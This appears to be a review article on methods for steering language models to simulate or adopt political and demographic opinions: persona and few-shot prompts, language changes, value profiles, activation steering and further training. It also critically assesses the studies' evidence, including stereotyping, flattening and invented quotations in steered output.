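Putting worked examples in a prompt is called *few-shot* prompting. Meister and colleagues gave the model a group's name and the group's real percentages on the five survey questions most similar to the one they were asking. When the models wrote sequences of 30 answers, these examples brought every model except GPT-3.5 significantly closer to the real distributions than a persona prompt that gave only the group's name.

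The examples also helped the crowd workers who did the same task, so the gain probably comes largely from information in the examples that would help anyone guess.

Persona prompts produced a clear stereotype on the questions about books. The table shows the average answers over 235 books and five models.

| How likely to read the book | Simulated Democrats | Real Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 13% | 33% |
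| Very likely | 25% | 12% |

Few-shot prompts made this gap much smaller. Both people and models were harder to steer on books than on political questions, perhaps because a party label is a better guide to someone's view of gun control than to their taste in novels.

The method needs survey results from the same group on similar questions, so it is least useful for groups that pollsters rarely reach and for subjects they haven't asked about.

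### Naming a country

For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues steered an Anthropic model toward six countries, including China and Russia, by adding the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the country named.

Some questions had large errors that the average didn't show. One asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and about 31% of Russians had answered "morally unacceptable". By default, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%, about 30 points too low. With Russia in the prompt, the probability rose to 73.9%, about 43 points too high.

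The most common Russian answer was "morally acceptable", at 42.1%, but the model gave that answer only 0.5%. The model was therefore wrong even if the prompt, which asks about "someone from Russia", is read as a request for the most typical answer. About 31% of Americans had also answered "morally unacceptable", so the two countries did not differ on this point. The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Durmus and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too little text from Russia to learn more than superficial associations.

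### Changing the language

Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish without naming a country. The model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, it gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries.

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025. They tested eight models on ten countries, using eight languages and asking for stated percentages. They chose countries where the World Values Survey had used a single language, and used the survey's own translations of the questions. They tested the change of language alone, with a persona prompt, and with a persona prompt plus five examples of the country's real answers. Switching from English to the local language raised the alignment score in more than 82% of the 240 combinations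 of model, country and method.

The table shows the scores for two of the countries, averaged over the eight models.

| Other steering | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and real answers | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Changing the language alone helped about as much as a persona prompt in English, and combining the two helped more than either. But the change of language did not help every model. With no other steering, GPT-5's score for Germany fell slightly, from 0.883 in English to 0.880 in German. When everything was in English, real examples did not improve on the persona prompt for Germany.

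The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Durmus and colleagues checked whether the speakers' country became the model's closest match, while Liu and colleagues checked whether the country's score went up. A country can easily gain 0.02 and still be well down the ranking. The studies also used different models and elicitation methods, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference in results.

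Debevc and colleagues gave language models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages and found that the language affected the results much less than an assigned political role did. In every language, a model playing a left-libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the test's map than to the opposite one. They conclude that the models probably apply one broadly shared picture of politics in all 14 languages, with small shifts between them.

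### Describing values

A value profile states what a group believes, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the group's name. Kim and colleagues built profiles for OpinionQA's 22 groups from 5% of the data. They estimated how strongly each answer expressed values such as tradition or benevolence, combined these estimates for each group, and wrote the result into a prompt. They then measured how often a model predicted the group's most common answer.

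| Model | Group's name only | Value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

The gains were uneven. For Phi-4, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional ones. The comparison favours the profiles, because they contain information from the groups' real answers and the names don't. Since the test counts only the most common answer, a model could do well on it while giving every member of a group the same opinion.

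Kim and colleagues also tested how finely prompts can control the strength of a value, with instructions ranging from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Of the ten models tested, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved least, and Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved most. Some values, such as conformity, hardly moved in either direction. Others, such as hedonism, were easier to strengthen than to weaken.

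Values in the same prompt also interfered with each other. When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the one marked strongest dominated the reply, and the model mostly expressed the values it was supposed to reject more weakly rather than rejecting them. A detailed profile may therefore produce a much simpler character than it describes.

### Political roles

Many experiments steer toward a political position rather than a surveyed group. Bernardelle and colleagues had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most answers fell in the left-libertarian quadrant whatever the persona. Answers from models with at least 70 billion parameters covered 37–49% of the map, compared with 14–35% for those with 7 or 8 billion.

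The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each persona. The table shows the average shift for two of the models, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or toward authoritarianism.

| Model and label | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, right-authoritarian | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, left-libertarian | −1.02 | −1.90 |
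| Qwen2.5 7B, right-authoritarian | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, left-libertarian | +2.83 | −0.40 |

With the right-authoritarian label, every model moved in the intended direction on both axes. The smaller shifts toward the left are expected because the models started on that side and had less room to move. Unexpectedly, Qwen2.5 7B moved to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian, and further than when told to be right-authoritarian. Two of the other three small models also moved the wrong way, while the large models all moved left as intended. One possible reason is that "libertarian" in American English usually means a supporter of free markets, and a small model may respond to that word but not to "left".

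Debevc and colleagues found a different failure. They assigned eight models a role in each corner of the map and a centrist role, then counted how often a model's most likely answer pointed toward its assigned corner. A model that ignored the statements would score 50%.

| Role | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-libertarian | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
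| Right-libertarian | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Left-authoritarian | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Right-authoritarian | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

Scores generally differed more between roles in larger models. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −2.73 on the economic axis with no role, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. But the left-authoritarian role worked only on the economic axis. Averaged over all the models except the smallest, 74% of the economic answers were left-leaning, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian.

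Refusals can't explain this, because a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the models' written explanations on the social statements. Debevc and colleagues quote explanations that suggest another reason. Playing a left-authoritarian, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority, citing socialist equality and class solidarity. It also rejected "an eye for an eye", citing a preference for rehabilitation.

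The test scores both answers as libertarian, but a committed communist who favoured one-party rule might well give them too, so the questionnaire may cause some of the failure. Debevc and colleagues consider this a possible cause, along with gaps in the training data and the effects of safety training, but can't separate the three. Answers from real people on the authoritarian left would help test the questionnaire.

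Under the centrist role, Gemma 3 27B's answers mostly kept the same lean but became milder. On the economic statements, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. On the social statements, the direction of the answers hardly changed.

Longer role descriptions pushed the larger models further toward the economic extremes and made no difference to the smallest. This helps only if the goal is an extreme position. Neither study compares the models' answers in these roles with those of people who hold such views, so the studies show that prompts can move a model a long way, but not that it then resembles the people it is meant to portray. A role's influence may also be limited to the questionnaire, since the same roles had only a modest effect on the models' judgments when Debevc and colleagues used them in hate-speech detection.

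### Stereotyping and flattening

A steered model can misrepresent a group by exaggerating what sets it apart from others (*stereotyping*) or by understating how much its members differ among themselves (*flattening*).

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, trace these problems to how models learn. Text on the internet rarely states its author's identity. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well be outside the group, so a prompt that uses the phrase can produce outsiders' views. Flattening arises instead because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which reduces how often it produces the less common views in a group.

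They tested the first idea with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Members of 16 groups answered questions as themselves, and other people answered while imitating them. The researchers used six measures of similarity to check which set of answers each model's persona resembled more.

When asked what life is like for a member of the group, models playing a White person gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive, where identity made little difference to people's answers.

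Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real group members. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied. Neither change solved the problem, and names can't indicate every identity, such as having a disability.

*Value Portrait* (2025) also found that GPT-4o often exaggerated differences between demographic groups when it played their members.

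### Comparing spread as well as averages

An average can hide both problems. In this invented example, two parties of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. The standard deviation measures how widely each party's answers spread around its average.

| Public | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Standard deviation within each party | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
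| Real people | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Stereotyped | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Flattened | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 31% |
| Both | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 64% |

All four publics have the same overall average, 4.0, so a researcher who compared only that would find a perfect match every time. The party averages reveal the stereotyping but not the flattening. The last column comes from the formula

R² = (g²/4) / (g²/4 + s²),

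where g is the gap between the parties' averages and s is the standard deviation within each party. It shows that something is wrong but gives 31% for both the stereotyped and the flattened public. To tell them apart, we need the gap and the spread separately.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) made this comparison with recent models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. One survey had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows each simulated result for that survey divided by the human result, so 1 is a perfect match.

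| Measure | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

All three models stereotyped and flattened the parties, though Qwen flattened them only a little. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.20. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, was the furthest from the human results on every measure. But it answered all the questions in a single reply, which may have made its answers more uniform than those of the other two.

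The last row of the table shows that the simulated respondents mostly followed their party on every issue. Many Americans, especially those who pay little attention to politics, hold liberal views on one issue and conservative views on another. Separate averages and spreads would not reveal this mismatch.

Such errors matter to anyone who uses simulated respondents to study what shapes opinion. Neruda and colleagues describe an earlier study by James Bisbee and colleagues in which the simulated averages matched the real ones. But nearly half of the regression coefficients, which estimate how opinion varies with traits such as age, differed significantly from those in the human data.

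### Adding variety without adding noise

An obvious remedy is to say less about party in the prompt. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) tried this in a simulated social network run on GPT-4o mini. When the simulated users had full political profiles, every Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing parts of the profiles made the hostility less extreme, but removing more made the two sides less divided than real Americans are. The amount of polarisation depended on what the researchers chose to include.

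Researchers also raise the temperature, add life stories or tell the model that real people often hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weaken the excessive correlations mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. In their main survey, most people answered the same questions again ten days later, which allowed reliability to be measured as the correlation between a person's two answers. With these remedies, the reliability of Qwen's simulated respondents was only 33–59% of the human level. A simulated survey with two rounds would show about twice as much opinion change as really took place. Researchers should therefore ask each simulated person the same question twice, as well as checking the spread.

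Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person lasting differences from their party. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about each of six values, and on which issues they are more liberal or conservative than people with similar politics. These traits are drawn at random, and people who follow politics less depart from their party more often. The researchers then sharpen each person's answers to make them consistent, and adjust the totals to match published survey results for each party.

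With Qwen, this brought reliability to 95% of the human level, with correlations between unrelated issues only about 10% too strong. Among methods compared at the same reliability, the researchers' method had the smallest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. Its errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people, and the improvement for GPT-6.1-Sol was only partial.

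The adjustment also requires real results for the questions being simulated, so the method can help a researcher study how opinions combine within a person, but it can't replace a poll on a question nobody has asked.

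## Steering by changing the model's internal activations

*Activation steering* changes the numbers a model calculates while it writes, rather than the prompt it reads. It requires access to those numbers, so outsiders can use it only when the developer has released the model's weights. Nearly all the political experiments have used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Finding a political direction

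A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for Republican texts tend to lie to one side of those for Democratic texts, the line from the Democratic side to the Republican side is a political direction.

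To find it, researchers run texts from both parties through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, usually for the last token, which can carry information from the whole text. They then average each party's activations and subtract one average from the other. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a general formula for this *difference of means*. With R for the Republican texts, D for the Democratic ones and a(x) for the activation of text x, it becomes

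d = (1/|R|) Σ_{x∈R} a(x) − (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} a(x).

Alternatively, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives each number in the activation a weight:

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a(x) + b)).

The weights w form a list as long as the activation, so they are also a direction.

### Adding or removing the direction

Let h be the activation at the chosen layer and v the political direction, scaled to a length of 1. To push the model along the direction, the software replaces h with

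h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the push. A positive α pushes toward the Republican side and a negative one toward the Democratic side. To remove the direction, the software subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h·v is 3, and removing the part of h along v gives (0, 4). The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a push of 20% of that length adds 1 along v and gives (4, 4). The later layers continue from the altered numbers, and the software usually repeats the change for every new token.

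### Predicting lawmakers' votes

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a political direction in three models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked each model for a statement by the US president and by each member of the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in total. They then trained probes to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores. Political scientists calculate these scores from votes in Congress, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each probe used one *attention head*, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads.

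For politicians left out of the training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best correlation was about 0.15. The shuffled scores are a weak baseline, because much of the 0.85 could come from knowing each politician's party. With two equally sized parties whose scores don't overlap, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach 0.75.

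Without further training, the same probes also ranked 400 American news outlets from left to right. Their rankings correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by politically balanced panels, so the probes had not merely memorised lawmakers' scores. For 411 parties outside the United States, the overall correlation for Llama 2 was 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom but negative in some other countries, which suggests that the direction represents a largely American version of left and right.

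To steer the models, the researchers changed the activations of between 16 and 96 of the most predictive attention heads, at strengths from −30 to 30. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated the political slant of each essay without access to the steering strength. The correlation between strength and conservative slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on subjects such as free speech. Ten people with differing political views also rated 21 of the Llama 2 essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

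### A direction from congressional tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used politicians' tweets instead of their votes. It tested the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. When asked directly, the model correctly named the author's party for 64.4% of the tweets.

Tam then trained a probe on each layer's activations and measured its *AUC*, the probability that a random Republican tweet gets a higher score than a random Democratic one. The AUC was close to 0.5 (no better than guessing) at the first layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and improved little afterwards. Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text.

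At layer 18, the trained probe had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on held-out tweets, compared with 0.715 for the difference of means. If the training and test sets both included tweets by the same lawmakers, the probe may have scored well partly by recognising their style.

In the main experiment, Tam gave the model 150 prompts on disputed subjects, many of them unfinished sentences. The software either removed the probe's direction or pushed along it by 15–30% of the activation's length. The table summarises four of the published examples. Medicare for All is a proposal to give everyone public health insurance, and "packing" the Supreme Court means adding justices to change its balance.

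| Start of the sentence | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Harm patient care and doctors' independence | Cover everyone more fairly | Be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Cause a public health crisis | Be reckless | Raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for democracy | A grave threat to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though constitutional |
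| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | The party's progressive wing | The radical left |

The model also invented quotations. When steered to the right on Medicare for All, it quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks predicting a tax increase of 20–30%, and when steered to the left on the Supreme Court, it quoted Barack Obama. The speakers are real and their politics mostly match the direction of steering, but Tam could not trace the statements to them.

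Steering also changed the answers to some prompts with no obvious political content. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam saw no political effect on advice about cars or home energy.

### Whether the political direction caused the change

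The published examples only partly support Tam's conclusion that the direction shapes the model's output in systematic and predictable ways. On Obamacare, pushing the model left and pushing it right both produced arguments against repeal, the Democratic position. On the Supreme Court, the push to the left produced an argument against adding justices, although the idea of adding them comes mainly from Democrats. In a follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam acknowledges that pushes sometimes moved the text the wrong way.

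Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 replies reversed their stance, so we can't tell whether the Medicare example is typical. The published examples also don't include the model's ordinary completions. A small model may invent quotations without any steering, and the reply on the Supreme Court contained an invented newspaper byline even when Tam had removed the direction. We would need to know how often the model invents such details without steering before we could attribute them to steering.

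Tam does not report a control that pushes the activations by the same amount in a random direction. This control is important because any large push might disturb the text. A random direction would typically be almost unrelated to the political one. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite), and with 4,096 dimensions it would typically be only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, between these two. If random pushes reversed as many stances as the political push, the direction's political content would not be the cause.

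*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used another control that keeps the same heads and strength but reverses the direction. The two signs should have opposite effects. Essays written by Kim and colleagues' models broadly pass this test, since they became more liberal with negative strengths and more conservative with positive ones. Damage to the model alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern. Kim and colleagues' shuffled-score test is less relevant here because it checked only whether the probes could read the activations.

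The replies also need careful scoring. Tam describes the model's reply about the Supreme Court, after the direction was removed, as left-leaning, although it calls packing the court a disaster, which is usually a Republican argument. Such judgments would be more reliable if they came from raters who don't know which version they are reading, including some from each party. The raters should score several replies per prompt, because a model's replies can also differ by chance.

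### Why removal did not produce neutral text

Removing the direction made the reply about Bernie Sanders a plain description, but several other replies were still clearly slanted. Tam suggests the slant may remain because the model's lean is spread across its weights, because partisanship occupies several directions, or because later layers rebuild the signal from information the removal missed.

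Removal can fail even when there is only one political quantity. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers, p + n and n. Here p is 1 for a Republican text and −1 for a Democratic one, and n is variation unrelated to party, such as the length of the text. The parties' averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5, this direction has an AUC of only 0.71. A trained probe can separate the parties perfectly with the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and leaves p.

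That is close to Tam's gap between 0.945 and 0.715. The gap in this example comes from one political quantity mixed with unrelated variation, whereas Tam takes the similar gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions.

Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), turns both numbers into n + p/2. The parties' averages still differ by 1 in each number, and later layers can use that difference. Adding the direction also changes the second number, which by itself carries no information about party. So the direction that best identifies a text's politics isn't necessarily the best one to add or remove.

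A direction might not have its neutral point at zero, even if it contained all the political information. In the follow-up study, Tam measured where 84 unfinished sentences fell along the tweet direction. The average Democratic tweet scored −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080, but the tuned model's average on the sentences was 0.169. By that measure the model was further right than the average Republican tweet, yet it wrote balanced replies.

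Style is part of the explanation. To break the score into parts, Tam trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second model that rebuilds each activation from a few *features* out of a large collection, in this case 64 out of 32,768. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The feature that added most to the tuned model's score responded to numbered points, citations and formal language, which were more common in Republican tweets. Removing a "partisan" direction may therefore change a reply's style as well as its politics.

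### Readable but not used

Even if a probe can predict a person's politics from a model's activations, changing those activations may have little effect on the text the model writes.

Kim and colleagues found such a case in Llama 2. One head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.84, almost as well as the best head in the model. But steering the predictive heads from layer 22 onward had almost no effect on the essays. The correlation between steering strength and the essays' slant was −0.02, compared with 0.54 when steering the earlier layers. Perhaps too few layers remained to turn the late changes into different arguments.

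*What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a similar result outside politics. In a task about social norms, a Llama model's best head predicted the right label with 78.5% accuracy, but steering with the selected heads did not improve the model's answers.

Later layers can also override steering. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, asked Mistral 7B about raising taxes on the rich while steering it to the right. They read each layer as if it were the last, to see which word the model would have produced there. "Negative" was among the leading candidates until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of a reply that the question is subjective. A leading word at a middle layer is only an intermediate result, though Hu and colleagues see the change as a gap between the model's internal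 intention and its output.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B using *feature steering*, which changes the model's activations along one feature at a time. Steering with a feature linked to attacks on President Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and steering with one linked to progressive advocacy made it call them a moral necessity. The tuned model gave a neutral description both times. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the political information in the model but stops it from affecting the text.

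"Cuts" is too strong, because Tam's first study changed the same tuned model's text by steering along the whole direction. The single features may have been too weak to change it. Bigelow and colleagues' results show how steering can appear to do nothing and then suddenly work. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward personas such as a psychopath and also put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. The effects of the examples and the steering added up in the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

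Suppose the log odds start at −6, which is a probability of 0.2%. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds raises the probability to only 5%, but adding another 3 raises it to 50%, and adding 3 more raises it to 95%. Bigelow and colleagues did not test political personas, so this is only a possible explanation of Tam's results. It does suggest testing a range of steering strengths before concluding that a direction has no effect.

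Prompts and steering may change some of the same internal states. Consistent with this, *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that liberal and conservative role prompts changed how models represented common words. Patterns that matched the role appeared about halfway through the layers.

### More than one left and right

A single left-right direction can mix up separate political issues. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but supports some left-wing economic policies. They divided politics into four dimensions: equality versus markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They had GPT-4o write a left-wing and a right-wing statement about each of 970 news headlines, then used the statements to find a separate direction for each dimension in eight small models.

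At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality (left) had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for state authority (right). Steering toward equality at that layer would also have steered the model toward authority. By layer 28, the similarity was −0.17, so the choice of layer mattered as well as the choice of dimensions.

The separate probes also did better than a single left-right probe on statements from other sources, which supports using several dimensions. But some of the probes' accuracy may come from vocabulary, since GPT-4o wrote the training statements from short definitions built on words such as "equality" and "market". Hu and colleagues' steering results are mostly individual examples, so they don't show how often steering along one dimension leaves the other three unchanged.

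### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages. Larger models generally scored further toward the left-libertarian corner, though less so in Turkish and Slovenian.

The researchers tried steering only on Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. They computed steering directions at 256 attention heads by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on English liberal and conservative texts. Earlier work on truthfulness had found this method more effective than using a probe's weights. The English directions also moved the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests the model represents politics similarly across these languages.

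But in several of them, steering produced many refusals and irrelevant answers. The table shows the average number of unusable answers to the test's 62 statements at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | No steering | Toward conservative | Toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
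| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When steered toward liberal answers in Turkish, the model gave no usable answer to more than half of the statements. Its new position on the map is therefore based only on the remaining statements, which may not be typical of the full set.

### Side effects

In October 2024, Anthropic published a case study of the side effects of steering 29 features related to social bias in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering changed the model's bias scores with little loss on general knowledge tests, but stronger steering made it worse at other tasks and eventually unusable. Some features also had effects that their labels did not suggest, such as one related to gender bias that also changed the model's score for age bias. A feature related to neutrality reduced several kinds of bias at once.

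Later work on politics found similar limits. In Kim and colleagues' tests, fewer than 40% of replies were coherent at steering strengths beyond 30 in either direction. Even at a strength of 20, Llama 2 wrote an essay stating that people should be able to marry someone of either sex, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A rater could reasonably call this essay more conservative than the unsteered one, but it doesn't express a position that a conservative would recognise.

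Weak scoring can hide such damage. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to reduce political bias in two small models and measured it largely by counting keywords. Their formula counts the words from each side's list and divides the difference by the total. "Capitalism and competition ruin lives" would count as entirely right-wing because "capitalism" and "competition" are both on the right-wing list. A reply with no listed words would count as unbiased, even if it was one-sided or irrelevant to the question. They report that steering cut social bias by about 50%, but with this measure, vaguer replies could account for part of the reduction.

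Their quality score takes points off for very short or very long replies, repeated words and a lack of grammatical sentences. Tam's invented quotation from Mo Brooks could pass these checks, so researchers also need to test accuracy. They could ask the steered model political and non-political factual questions with known answers, and check any names, quotations and figures in its essays.

Researchers can measure fluency by calculating the steered text's perplexity under an unsteered model, but they also need to count repetitions. At a strength of −50, Mistral 7B repeated "or are not able to work" over and over, and such a loop is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low. Researchers should run all these tests at every strength, including zero, and with random directions. They should also test a persona prompt that shifts the text's politics by the same amount, to see whether steering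 the activations reduces accuracy more than prompting does.

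## Steering by further training

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned earlier, so the effect lasts even when the prompt doesn't mention politics. A persona prompt or a change to the activations, by contrast, works only while someone applies it. Developers further train every chatbot before release, and this may be one source of the default lean.

### Training text

A model might lean left because the text it learned from does. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether further training on partisan text can shift a model's political position. They trained two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit, after using a classifier to remove text that looked hateful. They compared the models' positions on the Political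 Compass Test before and after this training.

The models generally moved toward the politics of the text they were trained on. Left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit moved RoBERTa's social position more than news did (1.60 versus 0.64 on average), while news moved its economic position more (0.90 versus 0.61). Longer training on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

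The results for GPT-2 are less reliable than those for RoBERTa. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so Feng and colleagues could compare the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". For GPT-2, they used a ready-made classifier to judge its written replies. *Only a Little to the Left* later tried the same approach on newer models and found it too inaccurate to use without extra training.

The partisan text also affected performance on other tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, those previously trained on left-wing text scored one or two points higher at detecting hate speech against Black people than the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts. The right-wing Reddit version did best at detecting hate speech against White people.

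So training text can give a model a political lean, but this doesn't show that ordinary training text leans left. Lerner and Yvon found that base models predict social democrats' manifestos better than those of the radical right. That is more direct evidence about ordinary text, though differences in style could also explain this result.

### Human feedback

Comparing a base model with its tuned version keeps the original training text the same. The leftward shift that *Only a Little to the Left* measured this way appeared in all three of its model families, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The study calculated bias as

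bias = ½ [(agree − disagree) on right-wing statements − (agree − disagree) on left-wing statements],

where "agree" and "disagree" are shares of the model's answers. The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

The base models' average of about 0 is poor evidence that the training text was politically neutral. A model that agreed with everything or answered at random could also average about 0. The average also combines widely different scores. With one opening instruction, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left-wing, and with another it scored far to the right. Tuning may have added the lean, or it may have made the model coherent enough to show a lean that was already there.

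Tuning doesn't always have the same result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both tuned, but in this study GPT-3.5 was well to the left and GPT-4 was close to the centre. Durmus and colleagues found no strong effect from the amount of human feedback training. The content of the examples probably matters more, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with partisan mixtures.

### Reward models

In one common form of human feedback training, the developer first trains a *reward model*, which scores possible replies. It learns from pairs of replies in which an annotator preferred one to the other. If the two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

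P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, so opinions built into the scores can pass to the chatbot.

*Reward Model Perspectives* used seven open reward models to score every answer option for 493 OpinionQA questions. It converted the scores into a share for each option, using a version of the same formula, and compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with strong political views and some religious groups ranked low. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the reward models (average rank correlation 0.67).

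This profile looks more like that of the base models than the liberal, educated and well-off profile of OpenAI's early tuned models. The entropy objection applies here too if a reward model scores all the options about equally. The shares also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores in the example to 4 and 2 raises the preferred reply's share from 73% to 88% without changing which reply is preferred.

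The study did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so it can't show which opinions a chatbot would learn from them. Naming a group in the prompt hardly changed the reward models' scores, and the models usually matched the group better without the prompt. A developer therefore can't count on fixing a reward model by specifying in the prompt whose preferences to use.

### Model size

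On the German parliamentary scale that Exler and colleagues used, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left of zero, those with 32 billion averaged 14% and the largest averaged 22%. *Only a Little to the Left* found little effect of size, but it only compared models of up to 40 billion parameters, while Exler and colleagues tested models with 70 billion.

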